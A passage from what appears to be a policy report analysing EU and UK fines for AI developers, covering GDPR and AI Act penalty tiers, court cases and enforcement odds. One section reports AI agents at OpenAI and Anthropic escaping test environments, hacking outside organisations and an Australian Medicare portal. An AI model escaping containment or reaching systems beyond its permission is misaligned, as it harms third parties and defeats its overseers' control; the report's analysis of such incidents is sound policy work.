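At step 4 the authority checks the figure against the legal maximum, and at step 5 it considers whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The Board distinguishes between specific deterrence, the effect on the company punished, and general deterrence, the effect of the threat on other companies. If the fine seems too low to deter, the authority may apply a "deterrence multiplier".

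An authority could use this multiplier, which has no equivalent in the UK guideline, to allow for offenders who escape punishment, as Becker's condition requires. But the Board gives no formula for it, and the multiplier cannot raise a fine above the ceiling.

Step 5 also covers companies that say they cannot afford the fine. The Board allows a reduction only in exceptional cases, where the company shows that the fine would irretrievably jeopardise its viability. Making a loss is not enough by itself, which matters for AI developers because they may have large sales and still lose money.

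### Whose turnover, and in which year

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of Deutsche Wohnen (C-807/21), a German property company. Berlin's data protection authority had fined the company more than €14m for keeping tenants' personal records longer than necessary. The court held that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the "undertaking", a term from competition law for a whole economic unit, however many legal entities it contains. A parent company and the subsidiaries it controls are normally one undertaking. In competition cases, the courts presume control when the parent owns all or nearly all of the shares.

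The judges also ruled that an authority may fine a company without first identifying a guilty employee, but only if the breach was intentional or negligent. A breach meets that test if the company could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, even if it did not realise this. The authority does not have to show that senior managers took part in the breach or knew about it.

Deutsche Wohnen left some doubt about whether the group's turnover affected only the maximum fine or also the actual fine. The court addressed this in February 2025 in the case of ILVA (C-383/23), a Danish furniture chain that had kept the data of at least 350,000 former customers. Prosecutors sought a fine of 1.5m kroner, about €200,000, based on the turnover of the group that owned ILVA. The trial court considered only ILVA's own turnover and imposed 100,000 kroner.

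The Court of Justice held that the group's turnover determines the maximum fine. It added that whoever sets the fine must also consider the group when judging the offender's real economic capacity, since a fine that is trivial for the group would not be dissuasive. The group's wealth is one factor alongside the gravity of the breach and the others in Article 83, so the fine need not rise in proportion to it.

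This is close to the opposite of the rule the Court of Appeal applied to Bupa. The difference could be very large for AI developers. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose turnover in 2025 was more than $400bn, so a 4% ceiling would be over $16bn whatever the AI business itself earned. An independent developer's ceiling depends on its own group's sales. A technology company with a minority stake in the developer would probably fall outside the undertaking unless it had a decisive influence over the developer's conduct.

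The EDPB, following competition law, reads the "preceding" financial year as the one before the authority's decision, not the one before the breach. If a young developer breaks the rules when its turnover is €2bn, and the authority decides the case three years later, when turnover has reached €20bn, the upper ceiling will have risen from €80m to €800m. This partly answers the worry that fines are lowest for fast-growing companies with the most to gain, although the prospect of a higher ceiling will not deter a developer that expects to fail.

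### How far below the ceiling the fines have been

The largest fine in the GDPR's first seven years was the €1.2bn that Ireland's authority imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending European users' data to the United States. The table compares it with some of the other largest fines. All the cases involved upper-tier breaches. Turnover is the whole group's for the year before the decision, converted into euros at average exchange rates. The figure for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, comes from press reports. The fines are as first imposed, before any appeal.

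| Company fined (group) | Year | Fine | Group turnover | Fine as a share of turnover | Fine as a share of the 4% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (Meta) | 2023 | €1.2bn | €111bn | 1.1% | 27% |
| Amazon | 2021 | €746m | €338bn | 0.2% | 6% |
| TikTok (ByteDance) | 2025 | €530m | €143bn | 0.4% | 9% |
| Instagram (Meta) | 2022 | €405m | €100bn | 0.4% | 10% |
| LinkedIn (Microsoft) | 2024 | €310m | €227bn | 0.1% | 3% |
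| Uber | 2024 | €290m | €35bn | 0.8% | 21% |

Four of the six fines were about 10% of the ceiling or less, the range where the Board's method would start for a breach of low seriousness. These were among the most heavily punished breaches in Europe, so the authorities probably didn't think them minor. The final version of the method came out after Amazon's and Instagram's fines but before TikTok's and LinkedIn's.

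Meta's case shows how the method can increase a fine. Ireland's authority had not planned to fine the company, but other national authorities objected, and the Board instructed it to impose a fine with a starting amount between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum. The final fine was 27% of the maximum, near the bottom of that range, but still the largest in the table, both in euros and as a share of turnover.

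Most of these fines are far larger than the British fines on very large companies. Even LinkedIn's, the smallest in the table as a share of turnover, was about nine times Tesco's by that measure. The comparison somewhat overstates the size of GDPR fines, because the table contains only the largest ones, and most GDPR fines are far smaller.

In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15m, mainly over its use of personal data to train ChatGPT. OpenAI challenged the decision. The fine was less than the €20m maximum that applies to even the smallest business in the GDPR's upper tier.

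### The AI Act's tiers

The AI Act has the same structure, with different percentages. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended by the Digital Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July 2026. Article 99 sets three tiers of fines for companies that make, sell or use AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants.

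| Breach under Article 99 | Ceiling for larger companies (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|
| Using AI in a way the Act prohibits | €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Breaching other listed duties, such as those on high-risk systems and transparency | €15m or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5m or 1% |

The AI Act caps fines for small and medium-sized enterprises at the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. These are firms with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of no more than €50m or a balance sheet of no more than €43m. A start-up with sales of €10m that breaches a middle-tier duty therefore faces a fine of at most €300,000, or 3% of its turnover, rather than the €15m the general rule allows.

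The Omnibus created another category, the small mid-cap, for companies that have outgrown that definition but have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150m or a balance sheet of up to €129m. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this as extending relief that smaller firms already had. But according to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, small mid-caps get the lower figure only for fines in the second and third tiers, not for prohibited uses of AI. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100m could be fined up to €3m for breaching transparency duties and up to €35m for a prohibited use.

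Authorities must weigh ten groups of factors when they set a fine under Article 99 of the EU AI Act. These include the gravity and duration of the breach, the company's turnover and market share, its cooperation, and whether it reported the breach itself. As under the GDPR, authorities also consider any financial benefits the company gained or losses it avoided.

### Fines for general-purpose AI models

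A separate rule, which the Omnibus left unchanged, covers providers of general-purpose AI models. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15m, whichever is higher. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), and by early December the Commission had not yet imposed a fine under it.

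A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds for a fine are breaching the Act's substantive rules, failing to answer a request for documents or information or answering it misleadingly, refusing the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate, and failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested.

All providers must document their models, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The rules closest to a safety duty apply only to models with "systemic risk", a class meant to cover the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. For models already on the market before August 2025,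 providers generally have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 101 sets the same ceiling for obstruction as for the breach itself. This is sensible, because a developer could otherwise be fined less for hiding the results of a damning safety test than for ignoring them. Article 99 does create that incentive for AI systems, since its ceiling for misleading an authority is only 1% of turnover.

Article 101's list of factors is much shorter than Article 99's. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, the principles of proportionality and appropriateness, and any commitments the provider has made to the Commission during a case or under a code of practice. The list leaves out financial gain from the breach. The Commission can still consider it, because Article 101 also requires fines to be dissuasive, and a fine smaller than the gain would hardly be dissuasive.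 But a developer's lawyers would no doubt point out that the legislators included financial gain in Article 99 and omitted it from Article 101.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models, sets no lower ceiling for small firms. Article 99 does, but only for fines "referred to in this Article". A start-up with sales of €10m that trains a general-purpose model can therefore face a fine of up to €15m, one and a half times its turnover, while a start-up of the same size that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model could pay at most €300,000. The harsher rule seems better for deterrence, since a small company can train a dangerous model. Even so, €15m may be little compared with what a well-funded start-up could gain from an early release.

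The AI Act leaves open whether the cap on an Article 101 fine depends on the turnover of the provider alone or of its whole group. Article 99 bases its percentages on the turnover of an "undertaking", a term that covers the whole group under the GDPR, but Article 101 refers only to the turnover of "providers". A subsidiary that trains models for a much larger group could therefore argue that only its own sales count. The Commission would reply that a cap is not dissuasive if the group can lower it by reorganising. That argument is close to the reasoning in ILVA, and the Commission would probably win. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the point.

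### When the developer also runs the chatbot

Most frontier developers sell products built on their own models, so they can face both sets of rules. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had only loosely defined powers over those products before the Omnibus. New Articles 75 to 75d make it the sole enforcer for most AI systems where the same provider or undertaking developed both the system and the model. The Office can fine the developer under Article 99, and the 3% tier then covers breaches of any applicable rule, including ones Article 99 does not list.

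The AI Office can also impose periodic penalties, which build up daily until the company obeys. The limit is 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. This presumably means 5% of an average day's turnover, because daily penalties of 5% of annual turnover would add up to a full year's turnover in 20 days. If so, a developer with a turnover of €20bn would pay up to about €2.7m a day, and the total would take over seven months to reach €600m.

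Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalties in passing but does not grant a power to impose them or set a rate. The AI Office can therefore impose daily penalties on a developer over its chatbot, but not over the underlying model.

### From suspicion to decision

The Commission set out the procedure for Article 101 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July. According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may turn to its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. It can request documents or evaluate a model before opening proceedings. For an evaluation, it may demand the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code, and every kind of access the developer gives its own employees.

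If the Commission opens proceedings and believes it has found a breach, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to submit a written response of up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. The minimum was 14 days in the March draft, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The provider can see the documents behind the findings. Outside lawyers and experts it names can normally read the whole file without redactions if they keep it confidential.

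The Commission then imposes a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if the provider gave it misleading information or broke a binding commitment, or if the risks of the model change significantly. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years begin when it stops, so a developer cannot wait out the limit while keeping an inadequately tested model on the market. Each investigative step, such as a request for information or the opening of proceedings, restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten years, excluding time spent in court. If a breach ended on 1 March 2027, the Commission would have until March 2032 to impose a fine. A request for documents in 2031 would extend that to 2036, and further requests could not extend it beyond March 2037. Once a decision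 is final, the Commission has another five years to enforce payment.

The regulation has no rules on how to calculate the fine. The Commission does not appear to have published a method elsewhere, so nobody outside it can say how large the fine for a typical breach would be.

The Commission might borrow from its 2006 guidelines on competition fines. Under them, it starts with up to 30% of the company's sales in the affected market and multiplies that by the number of years the breach lasted, subject to a ceiling of 10% of turnover. It must also consider raising the fine above the company's gain from the breach, where it can estimate that gain. A similar rule for AI models would make up for the omission of gain from Article 101 of the AI Act.

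### Restricting a model

The AI Act also gives the European Commission powers other than fines. Under the Commission's text of *Article 93*, it may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers to address a systemic risk itself, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

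Under the Article, the Commission can "request" that a developer withdraw a model, and the sanction for refusing is a fine under Article 101, so even this power depends partly on the size of the fine. A developer that valued its European sales at more than 3% of its worldwide turnover might in theory refuse and pay, although the Commission could fine it again if it kept refusing.

The Implementing Regulation lets the European Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

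This would let the Commission stop a release without having licensed it, which would bring the Act a little closer to a permissioning regime. The Commission would still have to spot the danger in time. The power may also be open to challenge. The Act's own chapter on supervising these models does not mention interim measures, and a developer could argue that procedural rules cannot create a power to ban a product.

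Data protection authorities can also order a company to stop an activity. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks.

### A developer with a turnover of €20bn

This example uses the same breach as the UK one, a release without the tests that safety staff had asked for, but places it in the EU. Here the developer saved €20m and has a worldwide turnover of €20bn, and the model counts as one with systemic risk.

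The ceiling under Article 101 is 3% of €20bn, or €600m. The managers had a written warning from their own staff, so the Commission could probably show at least negligence. If it adopted the Board's bands for seriousness, a low rating would give a starting amount of up to €60m, a medium rating €60m to €120m and a high rating €120m to €600m. Ignoring a warning about biological weapons looks highly serious, even if nobody has yet misused the model, so the starting amount would be at least €120m, or six times the saving.

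Past GDPR fines suggest a lower figure. The six in the table ranged from about 0.14% to 1.1% of turnover, which for this developer would be €28m to €220m. The bottom of that range is not much more than the €20m saved. In the UK example, a developer with a turnover of £10bn paid just under £15m, and the fine was that large only because the judge could add the whole saving to it. A European fine would probably be several times larger, but the developer's lawyers could be certain of little beyond the €600m maximum.

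The GDPR's upper ceiling would be 4% of turnover, or €800m. It would not apply to the skipped tests, because GDPR fines are for misusing personal data and a model can be dangerous without misusing any. If the developer had also trained the model on patients' medical records without a lawful basis, a national authority could fine it up to €800m, on top of the Commission's fine for skipping the tests. If both cases arose from the same conduct, the EU's rule against punishing anyone twice for the same offence could prevent or reduce the second fine.

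Losing sales might worry the developer more than either fine. Suppose a quarter of its sales, about €13.7m a day, are in the EU and all come from this model. If the Commission kept the model off the market, the lost sales would exceed a €120m fine within nine days and the €600m maximum within 44. The developer would lose less in profit than in sales, since it would save on computing and could move some customers to an older model.

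## Estimating whether, when and how much a developer would pay

The developer in the last example might expect a fine of at least €120m for a highly serious breach, but only if the Commission finds out about the skipped tests, proves its case and defends the fine in court. Becker's condition combines these steps into a single probability, *p*. No one has been fined under Article 101 yet, so there is no direct record for estimating *p*. The next best option is to break *p* into stages and look at how each has gone under older laws.

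### Six stages from breach to payment

Someone must notice the breach. The regulator must then open a case, prove the breach, impose a fine, win any appeal and collect the money. Let *p*₁ to *p*₆ be the chances of getting through each stage, given that the case has got that far. Then

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆

The chance that a company pays falls quickly when the regulator has to succeed at several stages. If the regulator has a 90% chance at each of six stages, the company pays in 53% of cases. At 80%, it pays in 26%. At 70%, it pays in only 12%, so the fine would have to be more than eight times the company's gain to deter it.

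One weak stage can keep *p* low even when the others are strong. If a regulator notices only one breach in five but has a 90% chance of success at each of the other five stages, its *p* is again 12%. Making success at those five stages certain would raise *p* only to 20%, while just doubling the chance of noticing a breach would raise it to 24%.

Courts often reduce a fine on appeal without cancelling it, as the Court of Appeal did when it cut Whirlpool's from £700,000 to £300,000. For a rough estimate, *p*₅ can therefore stand for the average share of the fine that remains after appeal.

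### What a delay is worth

The developer gets its gain at once but pays the fine years later. If it can earn a yearly return of *r* on its money in the meantime, a fine of *F* due in *t* years costs it, in today's money,

*F* ÷ (1 + *r*)*ᵗ*

If a developer can earn 10% a year on its money, a €600m fine due in five years costs it the equivalent of €373m today, and one due in eight years costs €280m. For a start-up whose investors expect 20% a year, the five-year fine is equivalent to €241m today.

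Interest can offset part of this. In competition cases, the Commission charges interest on fines left unpaid during an appeal, but the rate is well below the return a start-up's investors expect. A slow appeal only postpones payment, whereas a slow investigation can also raise the fine ceiling if the developer's turnover is growing.

### Britain: few prosecutions, nearly all successful

In the year to March 2025, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) issued over 4,400 notices, about 1,200 of which prohibited dangerous work, according to its *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025). The table compares HSE's other figures for that year with those for 2025/26. The 2025/26 inspection count is HSE's own provisional figure, and the rest of that column comes from *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026), an account of the meeting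 by the law firm Gordons LLP.

| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | over 13,200 | 14,927 |
| Prosecutions | 246 | 250 |
| Conviction rate | 96% | 88% |
| Total fines | over £33m | £34.5m |

HSE made more than 50 inspections for every prosecution in each year. This ratio does not measure the probability of prosecution, because many of the inspected workplaces had done little wrong and many prosecutions begin with an accident, not an inspection. Investigations are a better comparison. About 5,500 fell due for completion in 2025/26, or 22 for every prosecution.

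HSE rarely loses a prosecution. About 95% of its cases end in an early guilty plea, according to *An inspection of legal casework in the Health and Safety Executive* (2025), a review by HMCPSI, the official inspectorate of prosecution services. HSE is also fairly quick. In 2025/26 it finished 83% of investigations into deaths within 12 months of taking charge of them, and 95% of other investigations within 12 months of the incident. Its lawyers then have 12 weeks to decide whether to charge, and HMCPSI found that they met this deadline in all but one of the cases it examined.

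So under the 1974 Act an offender's best hope is that HSE never notices the breach or decides not to prosecute. That decision depends on more than the offender's conduct. Prosecutions fell 40%, from 361 in 2018/19 to 216 in 2022/23, although inspections rose slightly in the last of those years (British Safety Council, *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year*, 2023).

The high conviction rate may not carry over to AI. Fines in 2024/25 averaged about £140,000 per conviction, and a small builder facing a modest fine over an injured employee has little reason to fight. A frontier developer facing a fine of over £20m could afford to contest every expert report. However, the one-third discount for an early guilty plea would save it over £7m, and a rule like section 40 would put the burden of proof on the developer.

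### Ireland's uncollected fines

Under the GDPR the difficulties come later. Ireland is the most important country here because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Its regulator has imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*, and its total fines are almost four times those of France, which comes second.

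Ireland's Data Protection Commission has collected almost none of the fines it has imposed. The figures below come from The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) and, for 2025, from TheStory.ie's *Billions in data protection fines imposed, just €20 million collected*, which used a freedom of information request.

| Year of decision | Fines imposed | Collected by early 2026 | Share collected |
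|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €225m | €800,000 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | just over €1bn | €17m | 1.7% |
| 2023 | €1.55bn | €815,000 | 0.05% |
| 2024 | €652m | €582,500 | 0.09% |
| 2025 | over €530m | €125,000 | 0.02% |

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has collected little of what it has imposed because, under Irish law, a fine is not payable until a court confirms it. The Commission explains this beside its list of fines. If the company appeals, the Commission cannot collect anything until the appeal is over, and most of the large cases are under appeal. By the end of October 2024 it had collected €19.9m, according to The Irish Times' *Data watchdog collects only €19.9m out of €3.26bn in fines* (2024). More than a year later the sum was still about €20m, although the total imposed had grown by nearly €800m.

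The Irish figures show long delays in payment. More than four years later, companies fined in 2021 had still paid almost nothing, and at a return of 10% a four-year wait reduces the real cost of a fine by about a third. The figures don't show that a company fined in Ireland has a 99.5% chance of escaping payment, because most of the appeals are undecided and the companies can easily pay if the regulator wins.

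Some of the appeals will succeed. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled the €746m fine that the country's regulator imposed on Amazon in 2021. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The regulator had decided the case more than two years before the Court of Justice held, in Deutsche Wohnen, that regulators must show intention or negligence. The regulator may now reassess the case, but until it does, Amazon owes nothing.

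The Commission has a stronger record in competition law, but its cases there have been no faster. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice upheld a €4.1bn fine on Google for abusing its dominance through the Android operating system (*Diritto e nuove tecnologie*, 2026). The Commission had imposed the fine eight years earlier, in 2018, and Google's appeals had reduced it by only about 5%.

Large cases also compete with a regulator's other work for staff time. In 2025 the Irish regulator received 16,160 new cases and concluded 11,734, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). Many of the new cases were presumably small complaints from individuals, but the number received rose by 45% in a year, while the number concluded rose by only 12%.

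### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Only one European regulator has pursued a fine against a frontier developer over the launch of its chatbot through to a final decision, and it ended up with nothing. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. The Italian authority, the Garante, read about the bug in the press and opened a case on its own initiative (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). It imposed a temporary ban ten days after the bug, and on 11 April it agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made certain changes.

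The Garante notified OpenAI of its formal objections in January 2024 and decided the case that November, 19 months after the ban. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the data breach to it, had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data, had told users too little and had no system for checking their ages. It also found that OpenAI had not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023. It fined the company €15m and ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

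OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full €15m from a bank or insurer. The challenge had already suspended the order to run a campaign. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision, released the guarantee and left each side to pay its own costs.

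The court accepted the first ground, that the Garante was the wrong authority, so it did not need to consider the other nine. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR or whether €15m was too much. When a company uses data across several EU countries, the GDPR puts a lead authority in charge, which is the one in the country where the company has its main or only EU base. OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU until 15 February 2024, when the Irish authority accepted its Irish subsidiary as one. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then, and it had sent Ireland only those that were continuing. But the court, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, held that a case must move to the lead authority whenever one appears before the final decision.

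It is unclear whether Ireland can take over. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, criticises the court for not explaining how the Irish authority could acquire power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base in Ireland. If it could not, nobody can punish what OpenAI did at the launch. The article gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no EU base that a dozen European authorities are investigating. By the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat all their cases by opening an office and having it recognised a month before the first fine. The court would presumably answer that the cases continue under the lead authority, and several other authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. By March 2026, however, no other European authority had published a final decision on the launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. Digital Policy Alert's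 *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal by the Garante in its timeline.

The case passed the first four of the six stages and failed at the fifth, for a reason unrelated to how badly OpenAI had behaved. Three years after the bug, the company had paid only legal fees and whatever the guarantee cost.

The Garante did change OpenAI's conduct, but with a ban rather than a fine. Within weeks of the ban, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let users keep their data out of training and introduced an age check. Cross-Border Data Forum gives two more examples, both from Ireland in 2024. Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year after talks with the regulator, and X permanently stopped using such posts to train its chatbot Grok after the regulator went to the High Court. These results support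 having a regulator, but they are little evidence that fines work, since no company had paid one.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a developer could not repeat OpenAI's escape, because only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models and a case could not move to another authority.

### The first inquiries under the AI Act

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked outside organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three organisations.

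According to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed on 14 October that the Office had sent such requests, but did not name the companies. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

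On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The incidents were easy to notice because the companies made them public, and the Commission has moved quickly towards opening a case. Proving a breach may be harder. In *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market. Several lawyers think this exemption covers both incidents, since they happened during tests.

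The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could also point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this argument seems weaker because the developers had meant to keep the agents away from the real world.

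Much may depend on which models were involved. If a developer was testing a version of a model it already sold, the Commission could argue that the developer's duties had begun. The exemption looks stronger if the model had never been released. The developers may also have a defence based on timing, because OpenAI's breach took place before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August.

The research exemption matters beyond these two cases because a developer that cuts safety work often does so before release, and some of the worst risks, such as an agent escaping or a thief copying the model, can arise while the model is in the laboratory. If the courts read the exemption broadly, *p* for such breaches is zero, so the size of the fine is irrelevant.

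Even if the Commission wins, payment is years away. If it opened proceedings in January 2027 and took 19 months, as long as the Garante took between its ban and its fine, it would decide in August 2028. An appeal as slow as Google's would then end in 2036.

### Learning what happened inside a laboratory

Australia's experience suggests how much a government can miss. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

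That was an intrusion into a government system, whose owner had some chance of finding traces. A skipped safety test is harder to detect, because it has no victim until something goes wrong and the only evidence is in the developer's records and its employees' memories. HSE seldom faces this problem to this degree, because an inspector can see an injured worker or a missing guard rail.

A regulator has three main ways around this problem. One is a duty to report incidents. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the accompanying code of practice normally allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A three-month delay would plainly be too long. But the duty does not cover a skipped test that caused no incident, and a developer that expects a large fine has a reason to interpret "serious" narrowly.

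Access to the model is more useful here. If the AI Office runs the test the developer did not run and the model fails, it can ask for the developer's own results and find that none exist. The Office can also demand internal documents, and an inspector who knows what to ask for can find a gap in them long before anyone is hurt.

Employees are probably the best source. In the running example, the safety staff had asked for further tests in writing, so several people knew of the breach on the day it happened. EU law protects workers from retaliation if they report breaches of the AI Act, and British law already protects many who report a danger to health and safety or a breach of a legal duty. Despite these protections, an employee with valuable shares in the company may prefer to keep quiet, but a manager who plans to ignore a written warning has to consider that any of the staff who wrote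 it might send it to the regulator.

Frontier developers are also easier to monitor because there are so few of them. Britain has more than a million employers, and at 13,200 inspections a year HSE would need over 75 years to visit each one once, although councils inspect many of them instead. A regulator with a handful of companies to watch could keep staff at each one all year, and journalists and rival developers also watch these companies closely.

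But heavy fines could make detection harder. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed the summer's incidents themselves. If the first fines under the Act fall on companies that came forward, others may disclose less. A regulator can limit this by fining concealment much more heavily than the incident itself and by reducing fines for companies that report themselves, as the UK guideline does.

### A low and a high estimate

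These figures apply the six stages to the developer with a turnover of €20bn that skipped the tests. They are judgments, not measurements.

| Stage | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 30% | 80% |
| The Commission opens a case | 60% | 90% |
| It proves the breach | 70% | 90% |
| It imposes a fine | 80% | 95% |
| Share of the fine that survives appeal | 60% | 85% |
| It collects | 95% | 99% |
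| **All six** | **6%** | **52%** |

The low estimate assumes that staff stay silent and the Office relies mostly on what the developer chooses to send it. It also allows for a dispute over the research exemption, and for the Commission accepting a binding promise to improve instead of imposing a fine. The high estimate assumes that the Office has regular access to models and records, at least one employee is willing to talk, and judges treat the Commission's AI decisions much as they have treated its competition decisions. Collection is nearly certain in both, because a company with sales of €20bn can normally pay.

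For a fine of €120m, the expected fine is about €7m in the low case and €62m in the high case. Delay lowers both. If the developer pays after ten years in the low case and four in the high case, and can earn 10% a year meanwhile, the present value of the expected fine is about €2.7m or €42m, before any interest on the fine.

The chance of detection affects *p* the most. Raising it to 80% in the low estimate, with everything else unchanged, would increase *p* from 6% to 15%. Raising the share that survives appeal to 85% instead would increase *p* only to 8%.

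## Estimating what a developer gains by cutting safety work

So far the running example has included only the €20m the developer saved on tests, which is probably the smallest part of *g*, its gain from the breach. Skipping the tests also lets it sell the new model sooner. If the early release puts or keeps it ahead of its rivals, it can use that lead to win customers and raise money.

An outsider can use wages and computing bills to estimate how much a developer saves by cutting safety work. Valuing earlier sales requires guessing what customers would otherwise have done, and valuing a lead over competitors requires guessing how the whole industry will develop.

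### What the tests cost

Frontier developers publish long reports on their safety tests but seldom say what the tests cost. Staff pay gives a rough estimate. If 100 specialists each cost $1m a year in salary and shares, four weeks of their time would cost about $7.7m. Simple automated tests cost much less. In 2025 a team led from Princeton University ran 21,730 tests of AI agents for about $40,000. A trial of whether a model helps novices make a pathogen costs far more than automated tests because it needs volunteers, experts to grade them and perhaps weeks in a laboratory.

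The computing power for safety work may cost more than the staff who do it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's accounts for July to September 2026 include $5.0bn for computing power bought under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. A developer that short of chips gives up research or sales when it uses some of them for safety tests. If tests took up 1% of this short-term capacity for the quarter, they would cost $50m.

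€20m is a fair guess for one round of tests, but a developer could save much more by cutting safety research altogether. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported a year later that the team had never received anything close to that.

Better figures exist for how long testing takes. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, the Washington Post reported that staff had cut the tests for catastrophic risks to a single week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, where it had once given them months. The two newspapers relied largely on unnamed insiders, and OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, so the figures don't show how much safety was lost.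 But they suggest that a developer in a hurry can bring a release forward by weeks or even months. The example below assumes four weeks.

### What earlier sales are worth

The figures for Anthropic are the most reliable because they come from its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, though its quarterly accounts are unaudited. OpenAI is still a private company, and the figure for its quarterly revenue comes from one unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

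| Developer | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Growth on the previous quarter | Latest annual run rate | Latest valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0bn | 47% | $81bn (end of October) | $1.5tn |
| OpenAI | $10bn | nearly 50% | $50bn (end of November) | $1.25tn |

A company's run rate is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives OpenAI's. Alphabet's turnover is far larger, at more than $400bn, but most of it comes from advertising, so it is a poor guide to what the company would gain from releasing a model early.

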